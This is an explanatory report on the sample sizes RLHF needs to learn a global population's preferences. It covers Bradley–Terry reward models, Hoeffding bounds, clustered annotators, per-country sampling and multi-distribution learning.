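# How many people and comparisons are needed to learn the preferences of a diverse global population

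## What does it mean to learn a population's preferences, and what counts as a sample?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it mostly for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which first learn to write by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. After this initial training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to train it on, but people can pick the better of two answers, and RLHF uses these choices to train the model.

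The choices used to train a chatbot come from particular people, but a chatbot with users worldwide has to answer questions on which people disagree. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists the minimum number of people needed to represent a given population among the field's open questions. Any answer depends on what "represent" means and what one is counting.

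### From choices to a trained model

RLHF uses people's choices between a model's responses to a prompt, which is the message a user sends. For example, a user might ask, "My parents want me to send them part of my salary. Should I?" The model writes two responses. Response A stresses the duty to one's parents, and response B stresses the user's own finances. An annotator, a person whose judgements the developer records, reads both and picks one. That choice is a comparison, and a collection of comparisons is a preference dataset.

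Next, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, on this dataset. It takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single score for how much people would like the response. Finally, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from becoming too different from the original.

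Humans judge nothing in that last step, so the annotators' preferences affect later answers only through the reward model. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a philosophical paper with the same title as Lambert's book, note that if evaluators like short, simple answers to scientific questions, the model may learn to simplify until its answers mislead. Optimisation can also magnify small errors. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when optimisation is strong, even a slight difference between two responses' scores can shift a large share of the model's answers from one response to the other.

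RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert places it between training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. He also notes that AI-generated comparisons now perform about as well as human ones in academic work, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset.

### The Bradley–Terry model

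The reward model needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper in the line that led to present practice, used it to learn from people's choices between short video clips. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(annotator chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

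Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance of choosing A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Scores of 7 and 6 also give 73%, since only the difference enters the formula. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. During training, the penalty for each recorded choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty over the dataset.

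The formula describes one person whose choices sometimes waver, but RLHF applies it to many people. If 73 of 100 annotators firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, the best-fitting difference in score is about 1, the same as if all 100 leaned mildly towards A and each chose it 73% of the time. The first case is heterogeneity, meaning real differences in preference between people, and the second is random error. A single score per response doesn't show which of the two produced it. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard practice treats every conflict between annotators as error around a shared truth.

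### People, comparisons and prompts

When somebody reports the size of a preference dataset in "samples", the word may refer to people, comparisons or prompts. Consider an invented dataset. A developer hires 400 annotators and gives each of them 25 tasks. A task shows one prompt with four responses, which the annotator ranks from best to worst. Four responses form six pairs, so each ranking yields six comparisons. Five different annotators work on each prompt. The developer ends up with:

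- 400 people
- 2,000 prompts
- 60,000 comparisons

However, only five people judged each prompt. If the annotators each do another 25 tasks on new prompts, the dataset doubles to 120,000 comparisons and 4,000 prompts, but it still contains the opinions of the same 400 people.

The six comparisons from one ranking of four responses are also not independent, because an annotator who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI ran into this problem with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and the reward model's dataset had 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives between 6 and 36 comparisons, so if one contractor ranked each prompt, the dataset held somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2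 million comparisons. When the researchers shuffled these together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its training data instead of learning a general pattern) after a single pass. They fixed the problem by keeping all comparisons from a prompt together as one unit.

The three counts matter because, as Halpern and colleagues set out, a reward model has to generalise to responses that nobody compared, prompts that nobody included, and people whom nobody asked. Adding annotators helps it generalise to new people, but collecting more comparisons from the same annotators helps very little with this. Ouyang and colleagues ran a small test of generalisation to new people. They split their labelers into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training set. The drop is small,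 but all the labelers had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions. They claim alignment only to "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers.

*Position* (Sahoo et al., 2025), a paper on trade-offs in RLHF, gives a much larger figure of 10 to 100 million samples for global representation. We can compare such a figure with a real dataset only if we know what counts as one sample.

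### What a sample-size claim has to state

The sample complexity of a problem is the number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. The accuracy ε is the largest error allowed, and the failure probability δ is the largest allowed chance of exceeding it. Suppose 62% of a population would choose response A, and a developer sets both ε and δ to 0.05. The sample must then be large enough that, if the developer repeated the sampling many times with new respondents, the estimate would fall between 57% and 67% at least 95% of the time.

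A proof that some method succeeds with n samples shows that n is enough, but a better method might need fewer. Ruling that out takes a second proof, that no method can succeed with fewer than some minimum number of samples. The exact requirement is known only when the two numbers are equal.

Each proof also assumes a way of drawing the samples, which determines what n counts. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which concerns AI judges that predict how opinion divides, derives its error formula by assuming that each answer comes from an annotator newly drawn from the population. There n is the number of people, so entering the 60,000 comparisons in the invented dataset would be a mistake. Some results need more than one count. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives one requirement for repeated answers and another for answers where the annotator may abstain. Both requirements grow with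 the inverse square of the margin the test must resolve, so halving the margin quadruples the data needed. They also grow with the logarithm of the number of questions that must all be decided correctly.

### Five targets

ε measures an error in something, and "the population's preferences" can mean at least five things. They get harder roughly in the order below.

The easiest quantity to learn is the win share on one question, which *Judging with Confidence* defines as the average, across the population, of each person's chance of choosing one response over another. It is a single number, and estimating it doesn't require knowing how strongly anyone feels. Standard RLHF aims at something close to it. Halpern and colleagues show that with unlimited data and no constraint on the score each response can get, Bradley–Terry training ranks the responses to a prompt by their average win share against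 the other candidates.

Average utility accounts for how strongly people feel. Utility here is a number from 0 to 1 for how much a person values a response, and average utility is its mean over the population. Suppose 60% of people value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. If everyone picks the response they value more, A has a win share of 60%, but its average utility is 0.40 and B's is 0.66. A developer who wants the response with the higher average utility should train towards B, but Halpern and colleagues explain that developers cannot in general tell from single comparisons which response that is.

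A developer may instead want the same accuracy for every group, which accuracy on the whole population does not guarantee. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work on AI systems that reflect disagreement, gives an example with two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates matches the overall 50% but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. A small group may also have too few annotators to cover every prompt. If a group makes up 10% of the 400 invented annotators, it has 40 members, and under random assignment about 59% of the prompts reach none of them. *NUTMEG* (2025) uses simulated data to test a method for telling careless answers from real disagreement, with minorities of 10% to 50% and 3 to 15 annotators per item. The method needed more annotations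 to recover the opinion of a smaller minority.

The full distribution of preferences contains even more information, because it includes which combinations of preferences exist and what fraction of people hold each. A 50–50 split on the salary question could come from two opposed groups or from a population that hardly cares, and the groups might or might not match those on the next question. Collecting the same kind of answer from more people may not distinguish these possibilities. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* cites earlier work showing that feedback richer than a choice between two options can be necessary.

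Each individual's preferences are the hardest to learn. A random sample can be used to estimate a population's average preferences, but researchers can only guess the preferences of someone outside the sample from those of similar people. Each new user therefore requires new comparisons. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish this task from representing a population, because a system can predict one user well and still misjudge how opinion divides across a country, or the reverse.

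The order is not strict. Complete knowledge of every individual would settle the other four targets, whereas accurate win shares for every group would still leave average utility unknown. But data that is plentiful for one target can be far too little for another. The 60,000 invented comparisons might train a reward model that predicts typical choices well, because the model pools what it learns across 2,000 prompts. They cannot measure opinion on the salary question to within five points, because if the population splits evenly, the closest result five respondents can give is 40% or 60%.

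### What the annotators are for

Some developers need none of these population targets. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that annotators can play three roles, and that papers on RLHF rarely make clear which one applies. The role affects whom a developer should recruit and how many people they need.

On the extension model, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. The right answer is the one the designers would have given, and they may overrule any annotator who gives a different one. Coyne classifies InstructGPT under this model. Its researchers wrote the instructions, settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. The population to represent is then the design team, so the criticism that 40 contractors do not resemble humanity does not apply, and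 the developer needs only enough people to get through the work.

On the evidence model, annotators help the designers find something out. If the question is whether a medication dose is correct, annotators need expertise but don't have to be representative. Extra annotators help because of Condorcet's jury theorem. For example, if each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of 11 is right 92% of the time and a vote of 25 about 98%. Even a few good judges per question therefore help a lot. If the question is what a community finds offensive, annotation becomes a poll. The developer needs a representative sample and should keep the percentages instead of reducing them to a majority verdict. Disagreement between annotators is part of the finding, so removing people for it would be a mistake.

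In the authority model, Coyne compares annotators to a "mini-legislature" whose judgements bind the developer because of who the annotators are, whether or not the judgements are correct. Nobody elected the annotators, so their authority comes from their random selection from the population and the developer's consent to be bound. A very small random group may differ greatly from the population, so statistical precision sets a minimum size. That minimum doesn't establish how many people would make the group legitimate, and Coyne proposes no number. Coyne also raises the possibility that minorities too small to earn a place by proportion should still have some influence, which would require a larger pool or deliberate over-recruitment.

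Coyne recommends splitting annotation by subject and using a different procedure for each: extension for style, evidence for factual accuracy and offensiveness, and authority for political controversy. A single chatbot would then need samples of several sizes. Coyne leaves style mainly to the designers, arguing that a company has property rights in how its product talks. This is open to dispute, because Lambert describes style as most of what preference training changes, and people in different countries disagree about what sounds warm, blunt or respectful. A developer who thinks users have a claim over style would need to collect most of its data from a sample of the world's population rather than from 40 trained contractors.

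## How many people does it take to estimate one average for the whole population?

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of the world's adults would choose response A to the salary question, the response that stresses the duty to one's parents. If every adult is equally likely to be drawn and each person drawn answers once, 738 people are enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

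The figure of 738 people comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It assumes only that the answers are independent and that each lies between 0 and 1. Choices between A and B meet the second condition if A counts as 1 and B as 0, and their average is then A's win share. Utilities between 0 and 1 meet it too, so 738 people would also be enough to estimate average utility if they could report their utilities directly instead of choosing between responses.

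### Hoeffding's bound

Let μ be the population's average, X one person's answer, and M the average answer of the n people in the sample. The derivation starts with the probability that M exceeds μ by ε or more.

1. Pick any positive number s. M exceeds μ by at least ε exactly when e^(sn(M − μ)) is at least e^(snε). This step, which UBC's *Concentration*, a set of lecture notes, also uses, makes large errors count for far more than small ones.
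2. A quantity that is never negative can reach t times its own average at most 1/t of the time (Markov's inequality). The chance of the error is therefore at most the average of e^(sn(M − μ)), divided by e^(snε).
3. Because the answers are independent, that average splits into n factors multiplied together, one per person. Each factor is the average of e^(s(X − μ)).
4. For an answer between 0 and 1, each factor is at most e^(s²/8). The 8 reflects the largest variance such an answer can have, which is 1/4 and occurs when half the population answers 0 and half answers 1. The chance of the error is now at most e^(ns²/8 − snε).
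5. This holds for every s, so we can choose the one that makes the exponent smallest. That is s = 4ε, and the bound becomes e^(−2nε²).

The same steps bound the chance that M is too low, so the chance of an error in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.69, so for ε = 0.05 the formula gives 3.69/0.005, or 738 people. The table compares this with two other methods. Chebyshev's inequality is an older guarantee that uses only the variance, and the normal approximation is usual in opinion polling.

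| Largest error ε | Chebyshev | Hoeffding | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 738 | 385 |
| 0.03 | 5,556 | 2,050 | 1,068 |
| 0.01 | 50,000 | 18,445 | 9,604 |

The number of people needed grows much faster with accuracy than with confidence. Cutting the error margin ε from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies it by 25. Cutting the failure probability δ from 0.05 to 0.001, so that the estimate fails once in a thousand times instead of once in twenty, only raises the sample size from Hoeffding's bound from 738 to 1,521.

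### Why the normal approximation gives a smaller number

The average of many independent answers closely follows a bell curve, so about 95% of the time it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of the population average. The standard deviation of the average of n people's answers is at most 0.5/√n. Setting 1.96 × 0.5/√n equal to ε gives n = 0.96/ε², about half of Hoeffding's 1.84/ε².

Both calculations allow for an evenly split population. In that case, the tail of the bell curve shrinks at the same exponential rate as Hoeffding's bound, e^(−2nε²), but it is also multiplied by a factor that makes it smaller, as the formula in *An unbiased estimate for the mean of a {0,1} random variable* (2013) shows. Hoeffding's bound lacks this factor, so it requires more people. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved the original inequalities until 1995, when Michel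 Talagrand inserted "certain missing factors". With 385 people, Hoeffding's formula guarantees only that the chance of a five-point error is below 30%, while the bell curve gives 5%. The gap narrows proportionally as δ gets smaller. At δ = 0.001, Hoeffding's formula requires 1,521 people and the bell curve 1,083.

The smaller number, 385, comes from an approximation, so it carries no guarantee. If 385 people answer and the population is evenly split, the exact chance of an error above five percentage points is about 5.3%, slightly more than the intended 5%. That difference hardly matters for a poll, but the approximation can be badly wrong for small samples and rare opinions. For example, a view that 2% of people hold is absent from about two thirds of random samples of 20 people. All 20 answers in those samples are identical, so the estimated standard deviation is zero.

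### The size of the population

The formula contains no term for the size of the population. If 62% of adults would choose A, each random draw has a 62% chance of selecting someone who would choose A, whether there are a million adults or several billion. The sampling error depends on the number of draws and how much the answers vary. A larger population may be more divided, but the variance of an answer between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1/4, and the bound already allows for that maximum.

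Real surveys don't ask the same person twice, so the draws are not quite independent, but Hoeffding's bound still holds. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) states it for a sample drawn without replacement from a finite population, in a formula that again doesn't include the population's size. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) describes Robert Serfling's sharper version, which replaces n in the exponent with n/(1 − (n − 1)/N) for a population of N people. This can only reduce the number of people required. For ε = δ = 0.05, a village of 1,000 needs 425 people, a town of 10,000 needs 688, and a city of a million and the whole world both need 738.

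However, it is much harder to sample at random from the whole world than from a town, and the bound applies only to random samples.

### Why no method avoids the 1/ε² rate

No method can get the same accuracy from far fewer people. To see why, imagine two populations. In one, slightly more than 55% of people would choose A, and in the other, slightly less than 45% would. No estimate can be within five percentage points of both figures, so any method that achieves ε = 0.05 must be able to tell the two populations apart.

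The best way to tell the two populations apart is to see which response gets more votes in the sample. With 25 people, this picks the wrong population 31% of the time. The error rate falls to 16% with 101 people and to 5% with about 270, so no method can meet the target with fewer people.

The square arises because chance variation grows with the square root of the sample size. In a sample of n people, the expected number of votes for A differs between the two populations by 2εn, while the number in any one sample typically varies by about √n/2. Halving ε halves the difference for a given n, so it takes four times as many people to distinguish it from chance equally well.

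*Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) gives a general form of the argument, in which the number of people multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence must be at least ln(1/(4δ)). The divergence is the average amount of evidence that one answer provides for the true population over the other. For 55% and 45%, a formula in *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization* (2010) gives a divergence of 0.020, so at least 80 people are necessary. This bound is weaker than 270, but the same inequality applies when the best test is hard to calculate.

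Choosing people adaptively doesn't help much either. *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average* (Canetti, Even and Goldreich, 1994) proves that the required number of people grows as (1/ε²) · log(1/δ) even when a method uses earlier answers to decide whom to ask next and when to stop. Hoeffding's bound grows at the same rate, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

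### Many questions at once

A developer who has 2,000 prompts, each with one pair of responses, may want all 2,000 win shares to be accurate. If 738 people judge every pair, each estimate has up to a 5% chance of being off by more than five points, so the developer could expect as many as 100 estimates to be off by that much.

The union bound deals with this. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. For k questions it is enough to hold each one to a failure probability of δ/k, and the number of people becomes

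n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

The number of people needed grows slowly with the number of questions, k, because k appears inside the logarithm. For ε = δ = 0.05, it is 1,659 people for 100 questions, 2,258 for 2,000 questions and 3,501 for a million. The same people can answer all the questions, because the union bound doesn't require the errors on different questions to be independent.

But each of those people has to answer every question. At 2,000 questions, 2,258 people would give about 4.5 million comparisons. The number of people needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, so the number of comparisons grows slightly faster than the number of questions. This growth is mostly unavoidable if the questions are unrelated. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) shows that estimating M unrelated averages takes on the order of M/ε² samples in total. *The Price of List Replicability*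 (2026) gives the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for estimating the biases of separate coins.

### Choosing a policy from the data

A developer usually wants a model that makes good choices across all the prompts, rather than 2,000 accurate percentages. A policy is any rule that picks one response for every prompt, and its score is how often it picks the response that a random person would choose on a random prompt. This score is a single average, so if the developer chooses the policy before seeing any data, 738 random pairings of a person with a prompt are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points.

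Training uses the data to choose the policy, so the policy's score on that data is misleading. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) compares this to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck. Likewise, if 1,000 policies each agree with the population half the time and their errors are unrelated, the best score on 100 comparisons will typically be about 66%.

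The remedy is to collect enough data that every policy's score on the sample is simultaneously within ε of its true score, a property called uniform convergence. Lecture notes from Ohio State University show that this follows from the union bound for a fixed list of candidates, with the number of candidates replacing the number of questions. There are 2^2,000 ways to pick one of two responses on each of 2,000 prompts. The natural logarithm of that number is about 1,386, so the formula gives about 278,000 person–prompt pairs, or 139 per prompt. This is far below 4.5 million because the target is easier. A policy can score well on average even though 139 answers leave the win share on any single prompt uncertain by about eight points.

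The developer needs fewer samples if it considers only policies that follow some pattern. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of policies is. It is the largest number of prompts on which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of choices. The class of all policies on 2,000 prompts has a VC dimension of 2,000. A class with two policies, one that always sides with the family and one that always sides with the individual, has a VC dimension of 1.

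Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, applies this theory to the preferences of a population. A sample in Qiu's model is one random person's preference on one random issue, with important issues more likely to come up. If V is the VC dimension of the class of policies, then every policy's score on the sample is within ε of its score in the population, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of samples reaches

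(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

where c is a constant. People disagree on an issue, whereas the standard theorem assumes that each question has one right answer. Qiu gets around this by splitting each issue in two, one copy for the people who say yes and one for those who say no. Within each copy everyone agrees, the standard theorem applies, and V stays the same.

So the policy with the most votes in the sample is within 2ε of the best policy in the class, because the winner may look up to ε better than it is and the best policy up to ε worse. Qiu proves a similar result for issues where people rank N possible outcomes, with a sample size proportional to the number of issues times N log N.

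Qiu's results show how the data requirement scales, but they don't give a number for a chatbot because the constant c has no stated value. The VC dimension of a neural network generally rises with its number of parameters, so taken literally, the bounds would require enormous datasets for a large language model. But the bounds are sufficient rather than necessary, and a trained model may do well with far less data. In this report's terms, Qiu's population utility is an average of win shares, which can be high even for a policy that always sides against the same minority.

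Qiu also proves that some problems remain at any sample size. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A larger sample would measure this cycle more precisely but wouldn't produce a winner. Qiu's theorem extends Kenneth Arrow's result about voting to samples. With three or more outcomes and no restriction on how they may be combined, no rule can always respect unanimous preferences, rank any two outcomes only by how people compare those two, and produce a definite order whenever the population is not tied.

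### Several answers from each person

Qiu's formula and Hoeffding's both assume that samples are independent. But one annotator may give dozens or hundreds of answers, and those answers resemble one another. Suppose the developer wants to know how often people choose the shorter of two responses, averaged over people and prompts. Someone who likes short responses on one prompt will tend to like them on the next, so a second answer from that person adds less information than an answer from somebody new.

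The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if a person's answers are no more alike than those of strangers, and 1 if each person always answers the same way. Let σ² be the variance of a single answer. If a person gives m answers, the variance of their sum has two parts: mσ² from the answers themselves, and m(m − 1)ρσ² from the correlations between them. Independent answers would have only the first part. The ratio of the total to mσ² is the design effect:

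1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose 1,000 people each answer 50 freshly drawn prompts, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 50,000 answers are equivalent to about 8,475 independent ones. By the normal approximation, the margin of error is 1.1 percentage points, but a developer who treated all 50,000 answers as independent would report 0.4 points.

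| Answers per person (1,000 people, ρ = 0.1) | Total answers | Design effect | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.9 | 5,263 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 5.9 | 8,475 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10.9 | 9,174 |

However many answers a person gives, they count as at most 1/ρ independent answers, so these 1,000 people can't provide the equivalent of more than 10,000. The effective sample size of 8,475 applies only to this one average. For the salary question, the sample size is the number of people who answered it.

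The value 0.1 is an assumption, because nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among RLHF annotators, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Evidence from a related task suggests it could be higher. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had chosen to match sentences, and differences between annotators accounted for 29% of the variance from random factors. With ρ = 0.29, the 50,000 answers would be equivalent to only about 3,300 independent ones. However, three people are too few to estimate this figure well, and it is probably lower for comparisons than for ratings, because an annotator who rates everything harshly is equally harsh on both responses in a comparison.

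A developer who doesn't want to guess ρ can average each person's answers and treat that average as a single answer between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's bound then applies with n = 1,000 and guarantees an error of at most 4.3 points with 95% confidence, whatever the value of ρ.

That guarantee requires people to be independent of each other, and annotators who share an employer, a training session or a set of instructions may not be. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers a workforce of 1,000 people in clusters of 200, with one answer each. If the correlation ρ within a cluster is 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, and the 1,000 people give only as much precision as about 48 independent people. Even a tiny correlation matters when the whole workforce forms a single cluster. A formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) implies that matching the precision of 738 independent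 people then takes 2,814 people if ρ is 0.001. If ρ is above 0.0014, no number of people from that workforce is enough.

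## How does the number grow when every group must be represented?

A sample of 738 people is enough for a world average, but not for individual countries. The United Nations puts the world's population in mid-2025 at 8.23 billion, including 1.46 billion in India, 1.42 billion in China and 347 million in the United States, according to TRT Haber's *Türkiye, dünyanın en kalabalık 18. ülkesi oldu* (2026), a Turkish news report. If adults are spread in the same proportions, 738 random draws include about 131 Indians and 31 Americans. Hoeffding's bound then guarantees the win share on the salary question only to within 12 percentage points for India and 24 for the United States. Most countries would have at most a few people in the sample.

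A developer who wants the same accuracy for every group can sample each group separately or keep drawing people at random until the sample includes enough people from the smallest group.

### A separate sample for each group

By Hoeffding's bound, a single country needs about as many people as the whole world. With K groups that don't overlap, the total is

K · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The table applies this to the 193 member states of the United Nations, with δ = 0.05.

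| Largest error ε | One country | 193 countries, 5% chance of a larger error in each | 193 countries, 5% chance of a larger error in any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 142,434 | 345,663 |
| 0.03 | 2,050 | 395,650 | 959,982 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 3,559,885 | 8,638,294 |

The last column applies the union bound to countries instead of questions, which makes the total about 2.4 times as large. Without that correction, the developer could expect as many as 10 of the 193 estimates to be off by more than ε.

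Adding groups requires more people than adding questions, because one person can answer 2,000 questions but usually lives in only one country. The factor of K is unavoidable if the countries are unrelated. If they resemble one another, pooling information between them can reduce it, but the developer then has to rely on that resemblance.

### Random draws and the smallest group

Suppose instead that the developer draws people at random from the whole population. A group with share p receives about pn of n draws, so the number of draws needed is about

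n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²p)

For a group with a 1% share of the population, the total sample must be 73,800 people at ε = 0.05, 205,000 at ε = 0.03 and about 1.8 million at ε = 0.01. These samples include enough members of the group on average, but about half of all samples of 73,800 people would include fewer than the 738 needed. To be 95% sure of including 738, the developer needs to sample about 78,400 people.

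If K groups are all the same size, each makes up 1/K of the population, so random draws from the whole population require about as many people as separate samples from each group. Random draws require more people when the groups are unequal, and countries differ greatly in population. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants, so about one in every 820,000 people drawn at random from the world would live there. Getting 738 answers from Tuvalu this way would take about 600 million draws, whereas sampling 738 people separately in each of the 193 countries would take 142,434 people in total.

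Sampling a group separately requires a way to find its members. Addresses and telephone codes can identify people in a particular country, but no list exists of people who hold a rare religious belief or speak a minority language at home. The developer can still save annotation work by asking a short screening question first. It would have to contact about 73,800 people to find 738 members of a 1% group, but only those 738 would need to compare responses.

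### Crossing the groups

Estimates that are accurate for every country can still be inaccurate for young or old people within a country. The table shows how the totals grow when a developer combines the 193 countries with other characteristics and wants a separate estimate for every combination. The numbers of categories are illustrative, and the totals do not include a correction for testing many groups.

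| Groups | Number of groups | People at ε = 0.05 | People at ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 193 | 142,434 | 395,650 |
| … and 4 age bands | 772 | 569,736 | 1,582,600 |
| … and 2 sexes | 1,544 | 1,139,472 | 3,165,200 |
| … and 5 religious categories | 7,720 | 5,697,360 | 15,826,000 |
| … and 3 language categories | 23,160 | 17,092,080 | 47,478,000 |

Many of the 23,160 combinations would be empty or contain fewer people than the formula requires, so the developer could ask everybody in them. The totals are therefore somewhat too high, but finding the members of the rarest combinations would be very difficult.

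A developer could avoid the multiplication by requiring accuracy for each country, age band, sex, religion and language separately, but not for their combinations. The number of groups would then be 193 + 4 + 2 + 5 + 3 = 207. Each person counts towards five of these groups, so a sample large enough for every country would usually contain far more than 738 people from each of the other 14 groups.

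However, this can hide large errors. Suppose young women and older men choose response A 80% of the time, young men and older women choose it 20% of the time, and all four groups are the same size. Women, men, young people and older people then each choose A 50% of the time, so a model that predicts 50% for everybody is exactly right about each of them but wrong by 30 points about every combination of age and sex. Early researchers on subgroup fairness already stressed that guarantees for coarse demographic groups can hide such errors, according to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026).

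### When the developer also wants a world average

Equal samples per country give Tuvalu as many annotators as India. To get a world average, the developer has to weight each country's result by its population, so an Indian annotator's answer counts about 146,000 times as much as a Tuvaluan's. The average then depends mostly on the annotators from a few large countries, and the rest of the sample adds little precision.

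Let m be the number of people in each country's sample and W the country's share of the world's population. Hoeffding's bound also holds for weighted averages, if the effective sample size takes the place of n:

effective sample size = m / (sum of W² over all countries)

India has 17.8% of the world's population, China 17.2% and the United States 4.2%. Their squared shares are 0.0316, 0.0296 and 0.0018. The squared shares of the other 190 countries add up to about 0.008, according to the UN figures behind *Projections by countries*, a table from INED, the French institute for demographic studies. The sum for all countries is about 0.071.

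Accuracy within every country requires 738 people in each, or 142,434 in total. For the world average, the effective sample size is only 738/0.071, or about 10,400, so the design effect is nearly 14. The bound guarantees that average to within 1.3 points, compared with 0.4 points for the same number of people drawn at random from the whole world.

The loss is more serious with a small sample. If the developer can recruit only 10,000 people and divides them equally among countries, each country gets about 52. This sample estimates the world average about as precisely as 730 random respondents would, so the error is guaranteed to be at most about five points, compared with 1.4 for 10,000 random respondents. The national estimates are still poor, with errors guaranteed only to be within 19 points.

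When the samples are larger, the developer can increase the effective sample size by recruiting more people only in India and China, which account for almost nine tenths of the sum. Raising each of these two samples from 738 to 2,952 people adds 3% to the total number of annotators but almost triples the effective sample size, to about 30,000.

### One model for all groups

These calculations are for estimating percentages. Training a model to choose well in every group may take less data, because what the model learns from one group can carry over to others.

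*On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) studies this problem under the name multi-distribution learning. The learner can request a random example from any of K groups at any time. For preferences, an example would be a prompt and a choice that a random member of the group made. A model's error in a group is how often it gets that group's examples wrong, and its worst-group error is its error in the group where it does worst. OPT is the lowest worst-group error that any single model in the class can achieve. The learner has to come within ε of OPT with probability at least 1 − δ.

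For a class of |H| models, the number of examples needed is on the order of

(log |H| + K log(K/δ)) / ε²

The log |H| term is roughly the number of samples needed to learn from one group. K appears only in the other term, so extra groups add to that number instead of multiplying it. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao also prove a lower bound of nearly the same size.

Later work extended the result to infinite classes of models. For a class with VC dimension d, *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) gives the requirement as about (d + K)/ε² examples, leaving out logarithms. The best known methods that fix every group's sample size in advance need about dK/ε², as many as training K separate models would take.

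How much sampling on demand reduces the number of examples depends on d. For the class of all policies on 2,000 prompts, d is 2,000. With 193 countries, dK is 386,000 and d + K is 2,193, so sampling on demand needs about 176 times fewer examples if the constants and logarithms are similar. If the developer is only deciding between a policy that always sides with the family and one that always sides with the individual, d is 1 and there is no reduction. Almost all the examples are then used to check how each policy does in each country, and every country needs its own examples for that.

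### Why sampling on demand helps

The method in *On-Demand Sampling* works like a game between two players. One picks a model and tries to keep its error low, while the other picks a mixture of groups and tries to make that error high. The second player therefore moves weight towards the groups where the model does badly. Each new training example comes from the current mixture, so the learner collects more data from those groups.

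The two players need different data. A single example from the mixture is enough to update the learner's estimate of every model, since each model gets that example either right or wrong. Updating the mixture takes K examples, one from each group, but the algorithm can reuse them in later rounds. The total number of examples is therefore the sum of what the two players need, not the product.

Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao describe a case that shows the benefit more concretely. With convenient numbers, imagine 100 groups, of which one needs 1,000 examples to learn, ten need 100 each and the other 89 need only 10 each. The developer doesn't know which group is which. If it must decide everything in advance, it has to take 1,000 examples from every group, or 100,000 in total. With three rounds, it can proceed as follows:

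1. Take 10 examples from each of the 100 groups. This uses 1,000 examples and finishes the 89 easy groups.
2. Take 100 examples from each of the remaining 11 groups. This uses 1,100 examples and finishes ten of them.
3. Take 1,000 examples from the last group.

The total is 3,100. With only two rounds, the developer has to skip a step and needs more than 10,000.

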